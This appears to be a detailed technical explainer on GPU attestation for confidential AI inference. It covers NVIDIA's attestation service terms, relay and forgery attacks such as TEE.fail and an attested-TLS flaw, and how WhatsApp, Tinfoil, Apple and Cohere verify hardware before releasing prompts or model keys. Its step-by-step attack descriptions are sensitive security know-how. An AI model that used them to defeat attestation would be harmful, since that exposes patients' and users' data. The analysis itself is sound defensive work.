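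In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* still described the service key as optional but said it would become mandatory. Intel's guide, dated June 16, 2026, also treats the key as optional, but strongly recommends one for production use and warns that NRAS may slow down or interrupt service for customers without one. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation*, one key works for all three services. The key controls access and cannot sign certificates or results.

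NVIDIA (2026), in terms last modified on September 4, 2026, requires a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential computing software and services, even though the key is optional. Development is free, but a company must buy a licence before it offers a product to others. The free research service has separate terms (NVIDIA, 2025), which prohibit production use and do not guarantee availability. They also prohibit customers from using the service's output to develop competing products without NVIDIA's approval.

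Licensed companies must keep records of their production use during the subscription and for at least three years afterwards. NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect these records to check payments and compliance, normally no more than once a year. If an audit finds an underpayment, the company owes the difference with interest, and if the shortfall exceeds 5%, it also pays for the audit. The audit clause gives customers no right to inspect how NVIDIA runs its services or guards its keys.

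Other clauses protect customers like the clinic. A cloud operator that caches NVIDIA's output for its customers must not alter that output while presenting it as NVIDIA's. It must publish how often it caches the output and warn that NVIDIA's updates may be more frequent. It must also tell customers promptly about revocations and explain how to fix any resulting security problem. But the terms set no maximum age for cached data, so the clinic has to read the operator's documentation to find *T*.

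The operator has also promised NVIDIA not to prevent its customers from using NVIDIA's services directly, so the clinic need not accept the operator's word that a GPU passed. The operator could still break that promise by blocking the clinic's connection.

NVIDIA (2025) targets 99% monthly availability for the attestation services used by paying customers, which allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month. The calculation excludes interruptions shorter than 15 minutes, all maintenance, and outages caused by cyberattacks. NVIDIA measures availability at a "health endpoint", an address that reports the service's condition, so a fault that affects only real attestations might not count. If NVIDIA misses the target, it only has to extend the customer's subscription by the length of the outage, rounded up to the nearest hour.

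The clinic has to decide in advance what to do during an outage. It can keep using a GPU that has already passed, but this lengthens *S*. If it needs to start a new server, it can use a local verifier with unexpired cached answers. After those answers expire, it has to either wait, which is safer for patient notes, or accept a GPU whose revocation status it does not know.

### What NVIDIA learns about its customers

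The evidence identifies the GPU but contains no prompts, patient notes or model weights. NVIDIA's privacy notice covers IP addresses and GPU certificates, and the September 2026 terms also cover data about the use of the service, the attestation data itself and usage data from NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA promises to delete the data when it no longer needs it, but sets no fixed retention period.

A local verifier reveals less, but its requests still give NVIDIA some information. A request for a RIM shows which driver or VBIOS version the clinic uses. An OCSP query about the GPU's identity certificate includes a serial number that NVIDIA can link to one GPU. A shared cache can hide when individual customers attest, because most of their queries never reach NVIDIA. If the clinic uses Intel Trust Authority with NRAS, NVIDIA still receives the GPU's certificates, but presumably sees Intel's IP address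 instead of the clinic's.

The legal terms list the "device unique identity key pair" among the data NVIDIA may collect, while the NRAS documentation refers only to the device's identity and certificates. A key pair normally includes a private key, but the wording is not evidence that NVIDIA collects private keys. The evidence NVIDIA's software sends to NRAS consists of the architecture name, the nonce, the SPDM messages and the certificates. These contain public keys and signatures, and NVIDIA says the private identity key never leaves a Blackwell chip. "Key pair" may just be loose wording for the public key, but NVIDIA does not explain the term.

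The same records could show roughly where a GPU is. An IP address often indicates a country or a data center, and NVIDIA can link it to one GPU each time someone attests that GPU through NRAS. Neither the privacy notice nor the terms list location tracking or fleet monitoring as a purpose for this data, although "security" is a broad category. This location would be unreliable, because an operator can send requests through a server in another country.

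## Linking the GPU's proof to the right machine and session

Suppose the clinic's verifier accepts a report because the nonce is fresh, the certificate chain ends at NVIDIA's root, and every measurement matches. A genuine H100 signed the report, but the clinic's notes may not go to that H100. A dishonest operator could connect the clinic's CVM to a program that imitates a GPU, and keep a real H100 in another server. When the verifier sends its nonce, the program forwards it to the real H100 and returns the correctly signed report to the verifier.

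This is a relay attack. The nonce does not prevent it because forwarding takes a fraction of a second, and revocation does not help because nobody has stolen the real H100's key. To stop it, the clinic has to tie the report to the encryption keys that will protect its notes.

### Agreeing on keys with the GPU

The driver in the CVM and the GPU agree on keys early in the GPU's start-up. Gu and colleagues found that the driver opens an SPDM session with the GSP, the GPU's control processor, before the GPU's resource manager starts, and that the session gives both ends the same master secret. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the two ends use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them create a shared secret over a link that other people can read. In the elliptic-curve form of this exchange, the driver picks a random number *x* and sends the point *x* · *G*. The GPU picks *y* and sends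 *y* · *G*. Each then multiplies the point it received by its own number:

*Z* = *x* · (*y* · *G*) = *y* · (*x* · *G*)

An eavesdropper sees both points but cannot practically calculate *Z*, for the same reason that nobody can calculate a private key from a public one.

Both ends then derive a separate key for each kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on the H100: six for the GSP, six for the security processor SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory. If the operator swaps in another GPU after the exchange, the new GPU lacks these keys, so it cannot read what the CVM sends. The original H100 also cannot start a second session until a reset has wiped its memory, so the operator cannot connect it to a different CVM while it still holds the notes.

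Diffie-Hellman alone does not identify the other party, so an imitation GPU can pick its own *y* and complete the exchange. In SPDM, the device therefore signs its side of the exchange with a certified key. But NVIDIA's driver accepts any certificate chain at this point and leaves validation to the verifier.

To exclude imitations, NVIDIA's design relies on the verifier fetching the attestation report over the new channel, but this is not enough by itself. An imitation that completed the exchange has the channel's keys, so it can decrypt the request, forward the nonce to a real H100 and return the answer. This relay fails only if the same key signs both the exchange and the report, and the verifier traces that key to NVIDIA's root. The imitation then needs a signature on its own *y* · *G* from an attestation key it does not have. If it instead forwards the whole exchange to the real H100,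 that H100 picks *y*, so the imitation cannot read the messages it relays.

The keys match automatically if the driver gives the verifier the same certificates it used for the exchange. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Nertney and Mandakolathur say whether it does, but an expert could find out from the driver's public source code.

### The ready state

A GPU in full confidential mode needs more than keys before it can run the clinic's model. The driver accepts no work until NVIDIA's attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's trusted computing software (NVIDIA, 2025). Nertney and Mandakolathur also put the SPDM session first, then attestation, then CUDA programs.

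Asad and Grunseid describe a stricter rule, under which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. This is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' observation that the H100 and its driver derive their keys before anyone can request a report. Asad and Grunseid measured performance on a B200 and did not test the rule, so the evidence better supports the ready bit as the mechanism that holds work back.

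The bit protects the clinic if it forgets to attest, but not against hostile software in its own CVM, because whoever controls the CVM can set the bit without checking anything. In developer mode the bit is already set when the GPU starts. NVIDIA says attestation will fail in that mode, but a customer who skips attestation can still run work on the GPU, with its performance counters open.

### Why the GPU's proof depends on the CPU's

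So far, a program inside the CVM has done all the checking. The clinic, in another building, receives only a message that the GPU passed, and the operator could have written that message. Also asking for the GPU's report does not solve this. The operator can start an ordinary virtual machine with a real H100, request a report that contains the clinic's nonce, and process the notes on an unprotected computer.

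The clinic therefore also needs evidence from the CPU, which signs a list of measurements of the CVM's software. Intel calls this signed list a quote. Asad and Grunseid describe checking an Intel quote and an NVIDIA report together, but two valid documents could still come from two different machines. To link them, software in the CVM can use a field in the CPU's report that it is free to fill. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending CVMs against physical attacks, calls this field the Report Data. One sensible design fills it with a hash:

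*D* = H(*n* ‖ *K* ‖ *E*)

Here *n* is the clinic's nonce, *K* is the CVM's public key for its connection to the clinic, and *E* is the GPU's report and certificates. The CPU signs *D* along with the CVM's measurements. If the clinic computes the same *D*, it knows that the measured software supplied this GPU evidence and this connection key.

Malicious software could still put a borrowed GPU report into *E*. The clinic rules this out by checking that the CVM's measurements match those of a program it has inspected, and that program accepts a report only from the GPU at the other end of its own SPDM session. The clinic's reasoning therefore starts with the CPU's signature, which identifies the running software. The software's code shows how the GPU was checked, and only then is NVIDIA's signature evidence about the GPU that will receive the notes. If the operator can forge the CPU's report,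 the GPU's report proves only that the operator can reach a genuine H100 somewhere.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server can make such a forgery cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on the work, describes an interposer that sits between a server and one of its DDR5 memory modules and records the encrypted traffic. Its second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000.

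The attack exploits the memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server CPUs, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore learn about secrets from repeated patterns without decrypting anything. Intel's older desktop design did not have this weakness, but Intel gave up that stronger protection when it extended encryption from 512 MB of memory to as much as 1 TB.

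The team extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation keys, even though the server was fully patched and in trusted status. They could then sign a false report for any supposed CVM, on any computer. The poster's AMD result is narrower. The team recovered signing keys from a cryptography library running inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 server chips. This shows that secrets can leak from a CVM, but it is not the same as extracting AMD's own attestation key.

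The team used the forged Intel report to pass off an unprotected program as a CVM, then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Their targets were two applications built on dstack, software from the company Phala Network for running programs in Intel CVMs. One hosts programming notebooks and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran unprotected. Goodin (2025), in Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, attributes this to NVIDIA's reports not being bound to the virtual machine that uses the GPU. A clinic using such an application would have received two valid pieces of evidence while the operator read every note.

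Intel (2025) responded that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. It listed the platforms concerned as its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors. AMD also considers the attack out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither company intends to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it could not change the encryption engine in existing CPUs with a microcode update, so they expect the attack to keep working for the foreseeable future.

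These replies are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's stated goal of protecting customers against interposers on the server's memory, because the CPU encrypts that memory and the CPU makers do not promise to withstand such attacks. A customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper would expect more protection than the whole system provides.

The clinic could try to reduce the risk by choosing a data center with good physical security. However, attestation does not identify who hosts the CVM, as Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can use it to impersonate a CVM in a guarded building if they can also divert the clinic's connection. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest accepting only particular CPUs that are known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor*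 has an organization vouch for its own machines. Both ideas would help a clinic that trusts the cloud company but fears an impostor. They help much less if the clinic suspects the cloud company, which controls the building and may also be the organization that vouches for the machines.

An attacker can sometimes forge the CPU's report without physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's protection that a malicious host can exploit with software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the flaw lets the host read and write a CVM's memory and forge its attestation reports. The clinic should therefore check that the CPU's firmware version is recent enough to include fixes for published software attacks before relying on the GPU's evidence.

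### The July 2026 flaw in attested TLS

The clinic also has to make sure that its connection ends at the right CVM. Its software would normally use TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Attested TLS adds the CVM's evidence to the connection, so the clinic can check the machine while setting up encryption. In early July 2026, The Register reported that attested TLS has a basic flaw, and SC Media UK summarized the report in *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*.

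The news coverage draws on two papers. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft internet standard. In these attacks, a connection meant for one server ends at another machine that the attacker has compromised. *Intra-handshake.fail*, by Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, covers relay attacks, in which the client accepts evidence from a machine other than the one it is talking to. Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) summarize the relay results and give a timeline in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. The first vendor heard about the problem in October 2025. The public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, appeared on March 26, 2026, more than three months before the press covered the flaw.

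The researchers modeled seven ways of tying evidence to a TLS connection and analyzed them with ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exist within its model. All seven supply the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two ends agree on keys, but none ties it to the keys that later encrypt the application's data.

The simplest method includes only a nonce from the client in the evidence. An attacker in the middle can open a second connection to a genuine CVM, forward the nonce, and return the CVM's evidence to the client, just as an imitation GPU could forward a nonce to a real H100. Including the server's public key makes this harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, included both the nonce and the server's key. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-33697* explains that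 an attacker who extracts the temporary private key can still relay the session, because the evidence is bound to that key and not to the connection.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to get the private key. *TEE Anchor* argues that, under its assumptions, the key can leak only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues write that the flaw is exploitable in practice without physical access. They probably disagree because they place different amounts of trust in the CVM's software, where a bug that exposes memory contents could give the key to a remote attacker.

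The flaw does not directly affect GPU attestation. The research covers the connection between a client and a CVM, not the SPDM session between the CVM and the GPU, and the flaw does not weaken NVIDIA's certificates or signatures. Van Lare (2026) also argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the hardware's root of trust is unaffected. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative to the vulnerable protocols, but the published attacks support this point.

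An attacker could still read the clinic's notes if the clinic receives the GPU's evidence over a vulnerable connection. The attacker could forward genuine CPU and GPU evidence from a healthy server, and the clinic would then encrypt its notes with keys that the attacker holds. The hash *D* would not prevent this if the attacker had the private key that matches *K*. SC Media UK names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected systems.

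Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. By then, both ends share a fresh secret, and the CVM can include a value derived from that secret in the evidence. A relay involves two connections with different secrets, so the value the genuine CVM signs does not match the one the clinic calculates. The formula for *D* would include this value alongside *K*.

*Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes the IETF moving towards the same approach. The editors of one vulnerable draft standard withdrew it on July 23, 2026, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory six days later. For existing services, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties evidence to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS library. Its developers tested it on a CVM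 with a Hygon CPU, so a clinic with an Intel or AMD server could not yet rely on their results.

### Systems with several GPUs

A large model may need all eight GPUs in a server, and one fake GPU among them would receive part of the clinic's data. Software in the CVM therefore has to check every GPU and any other chip that handles data in plaintext.

On Hopper, NVIDIA's protected PCIe mode gives one CVM all eight GPUs and the four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic between the GPUs. That traffic is unencrypted, so a compromised switch could read or alter it. The clinic therefore needs to attest the four switches as well as the eight GPUs, and NVIDIA supplies a separate program for this mode, the PPCIE Verifier. Giving one CVM the whole set keeps other customers off the NVLink network, but doesn't stop someone with physical access from tapping it.

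Protected PCIe mode also cannot replace its encryption keys during a session. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could record encrypted traffic for a long time and try to break the key. The counter that makes each message unique can run out, which crashes the application. To get new keys, the customer must shut down the CVM and start another, which then has to attest all 12 devices again.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but in its release notes from the same month, NVIDIA still allowed only one GPU per CVM and called this limit temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight B200s in one Intel CVM with NVLink encryption on.

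| Mode | GPUs in one CVM | Traffic between CPU and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through shared memory | None |
| Hopper, protected PCIe | 8, plus 4 switches | Encrypted, through shared memory | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through shared memory or directly with TDISP/IDE | None |
| Blackwell, several GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through shared memory or directly with TDISP/IDE | Encrypted |

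Blackwell's direct route between CPU and GPU relies on two standards. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) extends a CVM's protected area to a device such as a GPU, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link. The CPU and GPU must support both standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic. Asad and Grunseid's system still used shared memory. Its software encrypted each GPU's data on a single CPU core, which limited transfers to about 10 GB per second.

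### What the host can still observe

Even after a successful attestation, a hostile host can learn something from an H100's traffic. Gu and colleagues examined six paths between the CVM and the GPU. On the path for driver commands, plaintext bookkeeping data lets a host reorder or drop commands, and they found that a message's length can often reveal which command it carries. They also timed 4,394 memory transfers. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could estimate transfer sizes. When the GPU erases memory, the host can see the commands and tamper with the signals that report completion, because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. The host cannot substitute its own erase commands, because the driver signs them. The queue that sets up memory shared between the CPU and GPU has a similar weakness, while the path for reporting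 memory faults exposes only a pointer that shows when a new fault has occurred. None of these confirmed leaks reveals the contents of a prompt or a patient note, but the team could not see inside the closed CUDA software that carries them.

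## What AI services check before they release a prompt or a model

The clinic would probably buy access to a model from a service that already has attestation software rather than write its own. The safety of its notes would then depend on what that service checks and where.

A few services publish enough detail to compare. WhatsApp uses H100s for AI features such as message summaries, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the checks. Tinfoil, a smaller company that sells private access to AI models, documents its system in *Backend infrastructure*. Cohere, which develops its own models, describes the AMD and Intel CPU versions of its protected service, Model Vault Encrypted, in *Remote Attestation*. For model owners, NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture in which Trustee releases a decryption key only after checking the CPU and the GPU.

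| Service | Who verifies the GPU | Method | What else someone checks | What a pass releases | Can the end user repeat the GPU check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The CVM that runs the model, at start-up | Local | CPU, CVM software, public software log | The user's messages | No |
| Tinfoil | The CVM that runs the model, at start-up | NVIDIA's nvattest tool | CPU, CVM software, model weights | The prompt | No, but anyone can read the code that does it |
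| Cohere on AMD | A proxy on the customer's side | NRAS | CPU, CVM software, encryption key | The prompt | Yes |
| Cohere on Intel | Intel Trust Authority | NRAS by default | CPU, CVM software, encryption key | The prompt | Only by checking Intel's token |
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | Trustee | NRAS by default | CPU, CVM software | A decryption key, for example for a model | Not through Trustee, which answers to the key's owner |

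### WhatsApp

A WhatsApp user's phone sends messages to an orchestrator, a program in one confidential virtual machine (CVM). The orchestrator forwards them to other CVMs that run language models on H100s. Meta intends that nobody else, including its own engineers, can read the messages.

When a model's CVM starts, it requests a report from the GPU, validates it and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests (RIMs). Meta downloads the RIMs in advance, and the untrusted host passes them to the CVM. The host cannot alter a RIM without invalidating NVIDIA's signature, but it could supply a genuine RIM for outdated firmware. Meta writes the permitted VBIOS and NVSwitch versions into the CVM's software, so the CVM should reject outdated firmware. If any check fails, the CVM shuts down.

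The phone receives none of this evidence. Meta's list of the keys stored in the app includes AMD's root key but nothing from NVIDIA. Before sending a message, the phone checks an AMD-signed report on the orchestrator's CVM and checks for a signature from Cloudflare, an internet company that logs the software Meta has approved. The orchestrator checks the model's CVM in the same way. The phone therefore trusts the GPU indirectly. The AMD-signed report identifies the orchestrator's software, which accepts only a CVM running approved software, and that approved software does not finish starting without a genuine GPU.

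This reasoning fails if the approved software skips the GPU check, as it did in early 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a prelaunch review that Meta commissioned from the security company Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025. They found that the CVM switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested or verified a report, a flaw they rated as high severity. In their example, a Meta engineer builds a device that imitates a protected GPU, logs the messages and passes them to a real GPU with confidential mode off. The phone would not have detected this, because the CPU's report would still have been genuine.

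Meta added NVIDIA's attestation software, and the auditors confirmed that the software checks GPUs and switches before the main service starts. At that point, in spring 2025, Meta still only planned to check for revoked certificates. In its October 2026 paper, Meta states that the GPU check ensures that the chip's "cryptographic material can still be trusted", but does not mention OCSP in the steps it lists. Hess and colleagues recommended another review of GPU attestation once Meta had finished it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) does not mention such a review, but reports that Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems in the audit and partly fixed four.

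A second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the system. Its *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists the keys and certificates that each part of the service uses. The AMD entry names the company's root key, signing keys and CPU certificates, while the NVIDIA entry reads "similar to AMD, but less well documented". NCC Group did not review either company's key management, and it notes that both companies' protection technologies have "imperfect track records". Two outside audits therefore support Meta's claims about its own software, but neither provides evidence about how NVIDIA guards its keys.

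Meta considers defeating the attestation out of scope because it "would require collusion with our hardware vendors". But someone who stole a key from NVIDIA would not need the company's cooperation, and Meta's table of threats includes malicious insiders at vendors who compromise certificate systems. The defenses listed there, such as monitoring, physical security and anonymous routing, could make it harder to target a particular person, but the CVM would still accept a GPU with a forged NVIDIA identity.

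WhatsApp users can turn on reports that contain a record of what their phone sent, AMD's attestation report and certificates, and Cloudflare's signature. An expert could use these reports to repeat the CPU check. Meta lists no GPU evidence among the reports' fields, so the expert would have to examine the CVM's software to confirm that it checks the GPU. Meta promises to release the binaries to eligible researchers. However, Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not fully rebuild the CVM images from source code, which makes it harder to confirm what the binaries do. The WhatsApp app's source code is not public.

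Approved software can also be designed to send data out of the protected system. If web search is on, WhatsApp's model can write up to five search queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, and send them to Meta in plaintext. Users can see the queries and switch web search off. Even a short query could reveal a patient's diagnosis, so a clinic would need to know about such features as well as the attestation result.

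### Tinfoil

Tinfoil also checks the GPU when a CVM starts. The CVM runs nvattest, NVIDIA's command-line tool, and aborts startup if the check fails. The tool uses the local verifier by default, and Tinfoil does not mention changing this.

Tinfoil's client, like WhatsApp's, verifies the CPU but not the GPU. It contains AMD's root certificate and checks that the CVM's measurements match those of a published release. For the release, it relies on Sigstore, a public service for signing software and logging the signatures. It then confirms that the connection uses the key in the CPU's report.

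The clinic could examine Tinfoil's system much more closely than WhatsApp's. Tinfoil publishes the source code of its security-critical components and says anyone can rebuild the CVM image byte for byte. An expert could therefore read the code that runs nvattest, rebuild the image and compare its measurement with the one that AMD's CPU signs. These checks would be stronger evidence than Tinfoil's own claims, but somebody has to do them, and Tinfoil's account of its infrastructure cites no outside audit.

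Tinfoil also checks which model is running, which the GPU's report cannot show. It publishes a configuration file that contains a hash for each set of weights, and the CPU's report covers that file's hash. Whenever the CVM reads part of the weights from disk, Linux checks that part against the published hash. An operator who substituted a cheaper model would cause a mismatch.

A prompt passes through two CVMs, one that runs a router and one that runs the model. The client verifies the router, and the router verifies the model's CVM. The router's measured code contains a fixed list of the code repository for each model's software, and the router looks up the latest release there. Tinfoil can therefore update a model's software without changing the router, but it needs a new router release to switch the model to a different repository. The clinic can query the router to find out which model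 CVMs it has accepted, but it cannot always connect to them directly, because they restrict incoming connections.

If a server checks its GPU only at start-up and NVIDIA later revokes the GPU's certificate, the server could keep using the GPU until its next restart. Tinfoil's router repeats its check of the CPU evidence, but Tinfoil does not describe a repeated GPU check. Meta says it restarts its CVMs "regularly" but does not give an interval. Tinfoil's client also has an incomplete defense against old evidence, since Tinfoil still lists its freshness checks as a beta feature.

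Tinfoil begins its chain of trust with the statement that "Hardware manufacturers (Intel, AMD, NVIDIA) embed cryptographic keys in their processors". That is correct, but customers still have to decide whether the manufacturers did this securely.

### Apple's additional roots of trust

In June 2026, Apple began moving some of its AI processing to Google's data centers, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says the GPUs are Blackwell models and that Google's Titan security chip protects the start-up process.

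Apple describes more protection against a bad component than Meta or Tinfoil does. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, its software attestation is also "rooted in at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors". If this applies to the GPUs, a stolen NVIDIA key alone would not get a fake GPU accepted. Apple does not specify which roots cover a GPU, or who verifies the GPU's report. It promised more detail in an update to its security guide later in the year, and said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

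NVIDIA promises that nobody, "not even the system's builders", can look at users' data, while Apple states that it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attacks from outside the CVM. Apple's statement is more consistent with the published attacks on CPUs.

### Releasing a model's decryption key

A model owner can face the clinic's problem from the other side. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a company that has spent millions of dollars training a specialized model and wants to license it to a customer. The customer will run the model on its own infrastructure, where it could copy the weights. The owner can prevent this by controlling the key that decrypts them:

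1. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file.
2. The owner gives the decryption key to a key broker, a program that releases secrets, together with a policy that lists the acceptable hardware and software.
3. The customer starts a CVM, which loads the encrypted file.
4. The CVM sends the broker evidence about itself.
5. The broker has the evidence verified and releases the key if the result satisfies the policy.
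6. The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory.

Confidential AI gives two conditions for releasing the key: the program must run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and it must be a specific version of specific code. NVIDIA's reference architecture also checks the GPU. Software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) collects evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, and Trustee acts as the broker. NVIDIA tells customers to run Trustee in a trusted environment. In the licensing example, the model's owner has to trust that environment, because a customer who controlled the broker could rewrite the policy. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes a similar arrangement in which the owner keeps the keys in hardware security modules until attestation succeeds.

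The program asking for the key can be difficult to identify. Confidential AI uses a version of Kubernetes, a system for running many programs across a group of servers. Each program comes in a container, a package with the files it needs. The CPU measures the CVM at launch, before anyone knows which containers will run there. Two containers in one CVM therefore have the same attestation, so a customer's copying program could request the key as easily as the licensed one. To prevent this, Confidential AI also ties the key to the exact container and its start-up settings. A different container, or the right one with different settings, gets the encrypted file but no key.

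A late revocation can harm the model's owner more than the clinic. When NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate, the clinic can stop sending notes, so only the notes it has already sent are at risk. The owner may send the key only once, and someone who has used it to copy the weights can keep the copy. The owner should therefore request the certificate's current revocation status just before releasing the key, instead of relying on a cached response.

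Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers both prompts and models. It sets out design principles, using the H100 as an example, and does not describe a service that Anthropic operates. In one of its two designs for GPUs, only the GPU can get the key, so the CPU handles only encrypted data. In the other, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU. NVIDIA's driver works the second way, so a model owner has to check the CPU too.

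The paper requires the cloud company to "guarantee that the hardware-based root of trust is not compromised", for example by a leaked private key. A cloud company is poorly placed to guarantee this for an H100, because NVIDIA created the GPU's key and runs the authorities that certify it. The paper also cites a RAND report on protecting the weights of dangerous models from state-backed thieves. That report requires a TEE with protections against physical attacks. Intel and AMD do not include physical attacks such as TEE.fail among those their CPUs should withstand, so an ordinary confidential server would have trouble meeting that standard.

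When the prompt and the model are both secret, each owner needs its own assurance. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls for mutual attestation in this case. The clinic wants to inspect all the code that handles its notes, but the model's owner may want to hide the code that reveals the model's architecture. Meta compromises by keeping the weights and system prompts private but storing them in formats that cannot contain executable code.

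### One prompt, from the clinic to NVIDIA's root certificate

Cohere's service on AMD CPUs is the best of these for tracing a prompt from start to finish, because the customer's own software receives the GPU's evidence. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service is meant to prevent the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself from reading prompts or responses.

Suppose the clinic installs Cohere's proxy on a computer in its office, and a nurse asks for a summary of a patient's notes:

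1. Cohere's CVM has already generated a key pair. It keeps the private key in protected memory. Call the public key *P*.
2. The proxy sends a nonce. The CVM returns *P* with fresh evidence from the CPU and the GPU.
3. The proxy checks the CPU's evidence against AMD's certificates. It confirms that the evidence answers its nonce and covers *P*.
4. The proxy sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS and checks NVIDIA's signature on the result.
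5. The proxy compares all the results with an approved policy, which lists the expected measurements and requires confidential mode to be on and debugging to be off.
6. The proxy generates a temporary key pair, combines its private half with *P* in a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and encrypts the notes with the resulting secret. Cohere's load balancer forwards the message but cannot read it.
7. The CVM decrypts the notes, and the driver encrypts them again for the GPU.

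The clinic's encryption is only as good as its reasons for believing that *P* belongs to the right machine. Those reasons depend on the following signatures:

| Signed item | Key that signs it | What the signature supports | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU report, which covers *P* | The CPU's own key | The measured software supplied *P* | Proxy |
| CPU certificate | AMD's signing key | The CPU is a genuine AMD chip | Proxy |
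| AMD signing certificate | AMD's root key | The signing key belongs to AMD | Proxy |
| Policy release | A key certified through Sigstore | Cohere's release process produced these expected values | Proxy |
| NRAS result | NVIDIA's token-signing key | NVIDIA's verifier accepted the GPU | Proxy |
| GPU's side of the session key exchange | A key in the GPU | The GPU took part in the exchange | Driver in the CVM |
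| GPU attestation report | Attestation key (AK) | The measurements answer this nonce | NRAS |
| Attestation certificate | Device identity key (DIK) | The AK belongs to this GPU | NRAS |
| Device identity certificate | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | The DIK belongs to a genuine GPU | NRAS |
| Provisioner certificate | NVIDIA's model authority | The provisioner may certify GPUs | NRAS |
| Model certificate | NVIDIA's root authority | The model authority belongs to NVIDIA | NRAS |
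| Driver and VBIOS RIMs | NVIDIA's reference-value keys, with their own certificate chain | These are the measurements NVIDIA expects | NRAS |
| Revocation answers | NVIDIA's OCSP keys | NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates | NRAS |

NRAS checks the certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and the clinic's proxy receives only the signed result. Cohere acknowledges this dependence: "the only external verifier you rely on is NVIDIA, for the GPU". In principle, the clinic could pass the same GPU evidence to NVIDIA's local verifier and no longer depend on NRAS's token-signing key.

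No signature in the table directly connects the CPU's evidence to the GPU's, so the clinic relies on the approved software to connect them. Cohere's guide does not explain how the software does this. The guide also mentions measurements from a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip, but does not describe the key that signs them, so the full list may be slightly longer.

Cohere says its server software is open source and that customers can rebuild it to confirm the measurements in the policy. As with Tinfoil, the clinic can check this claim itself, but Cohere's guide cites no outside audit that has done so. The clinic would also have to examine the proxy, because a faulty or malicious proxy could accept a failed result, as WhatsApp's early software accepted an unchecked GPU.

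On Intel CPUs, the proxy checks a token from Intel Trust Authority instead of the raw evidence. Intel offers customers cryptographic proof that its service ran unmodified software when it issued a token. That proof covers only Intel's software, not NRAS, which still verifies the GPU by default.

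## What NVIDIA's keys control and how they are kept

Cohere's service relies on 13 kinds of signature for one prompt, and NVIDIA's keys, or keys inside its GPU, produce nine of them. This suggests a simple argument about the clinic's notes:

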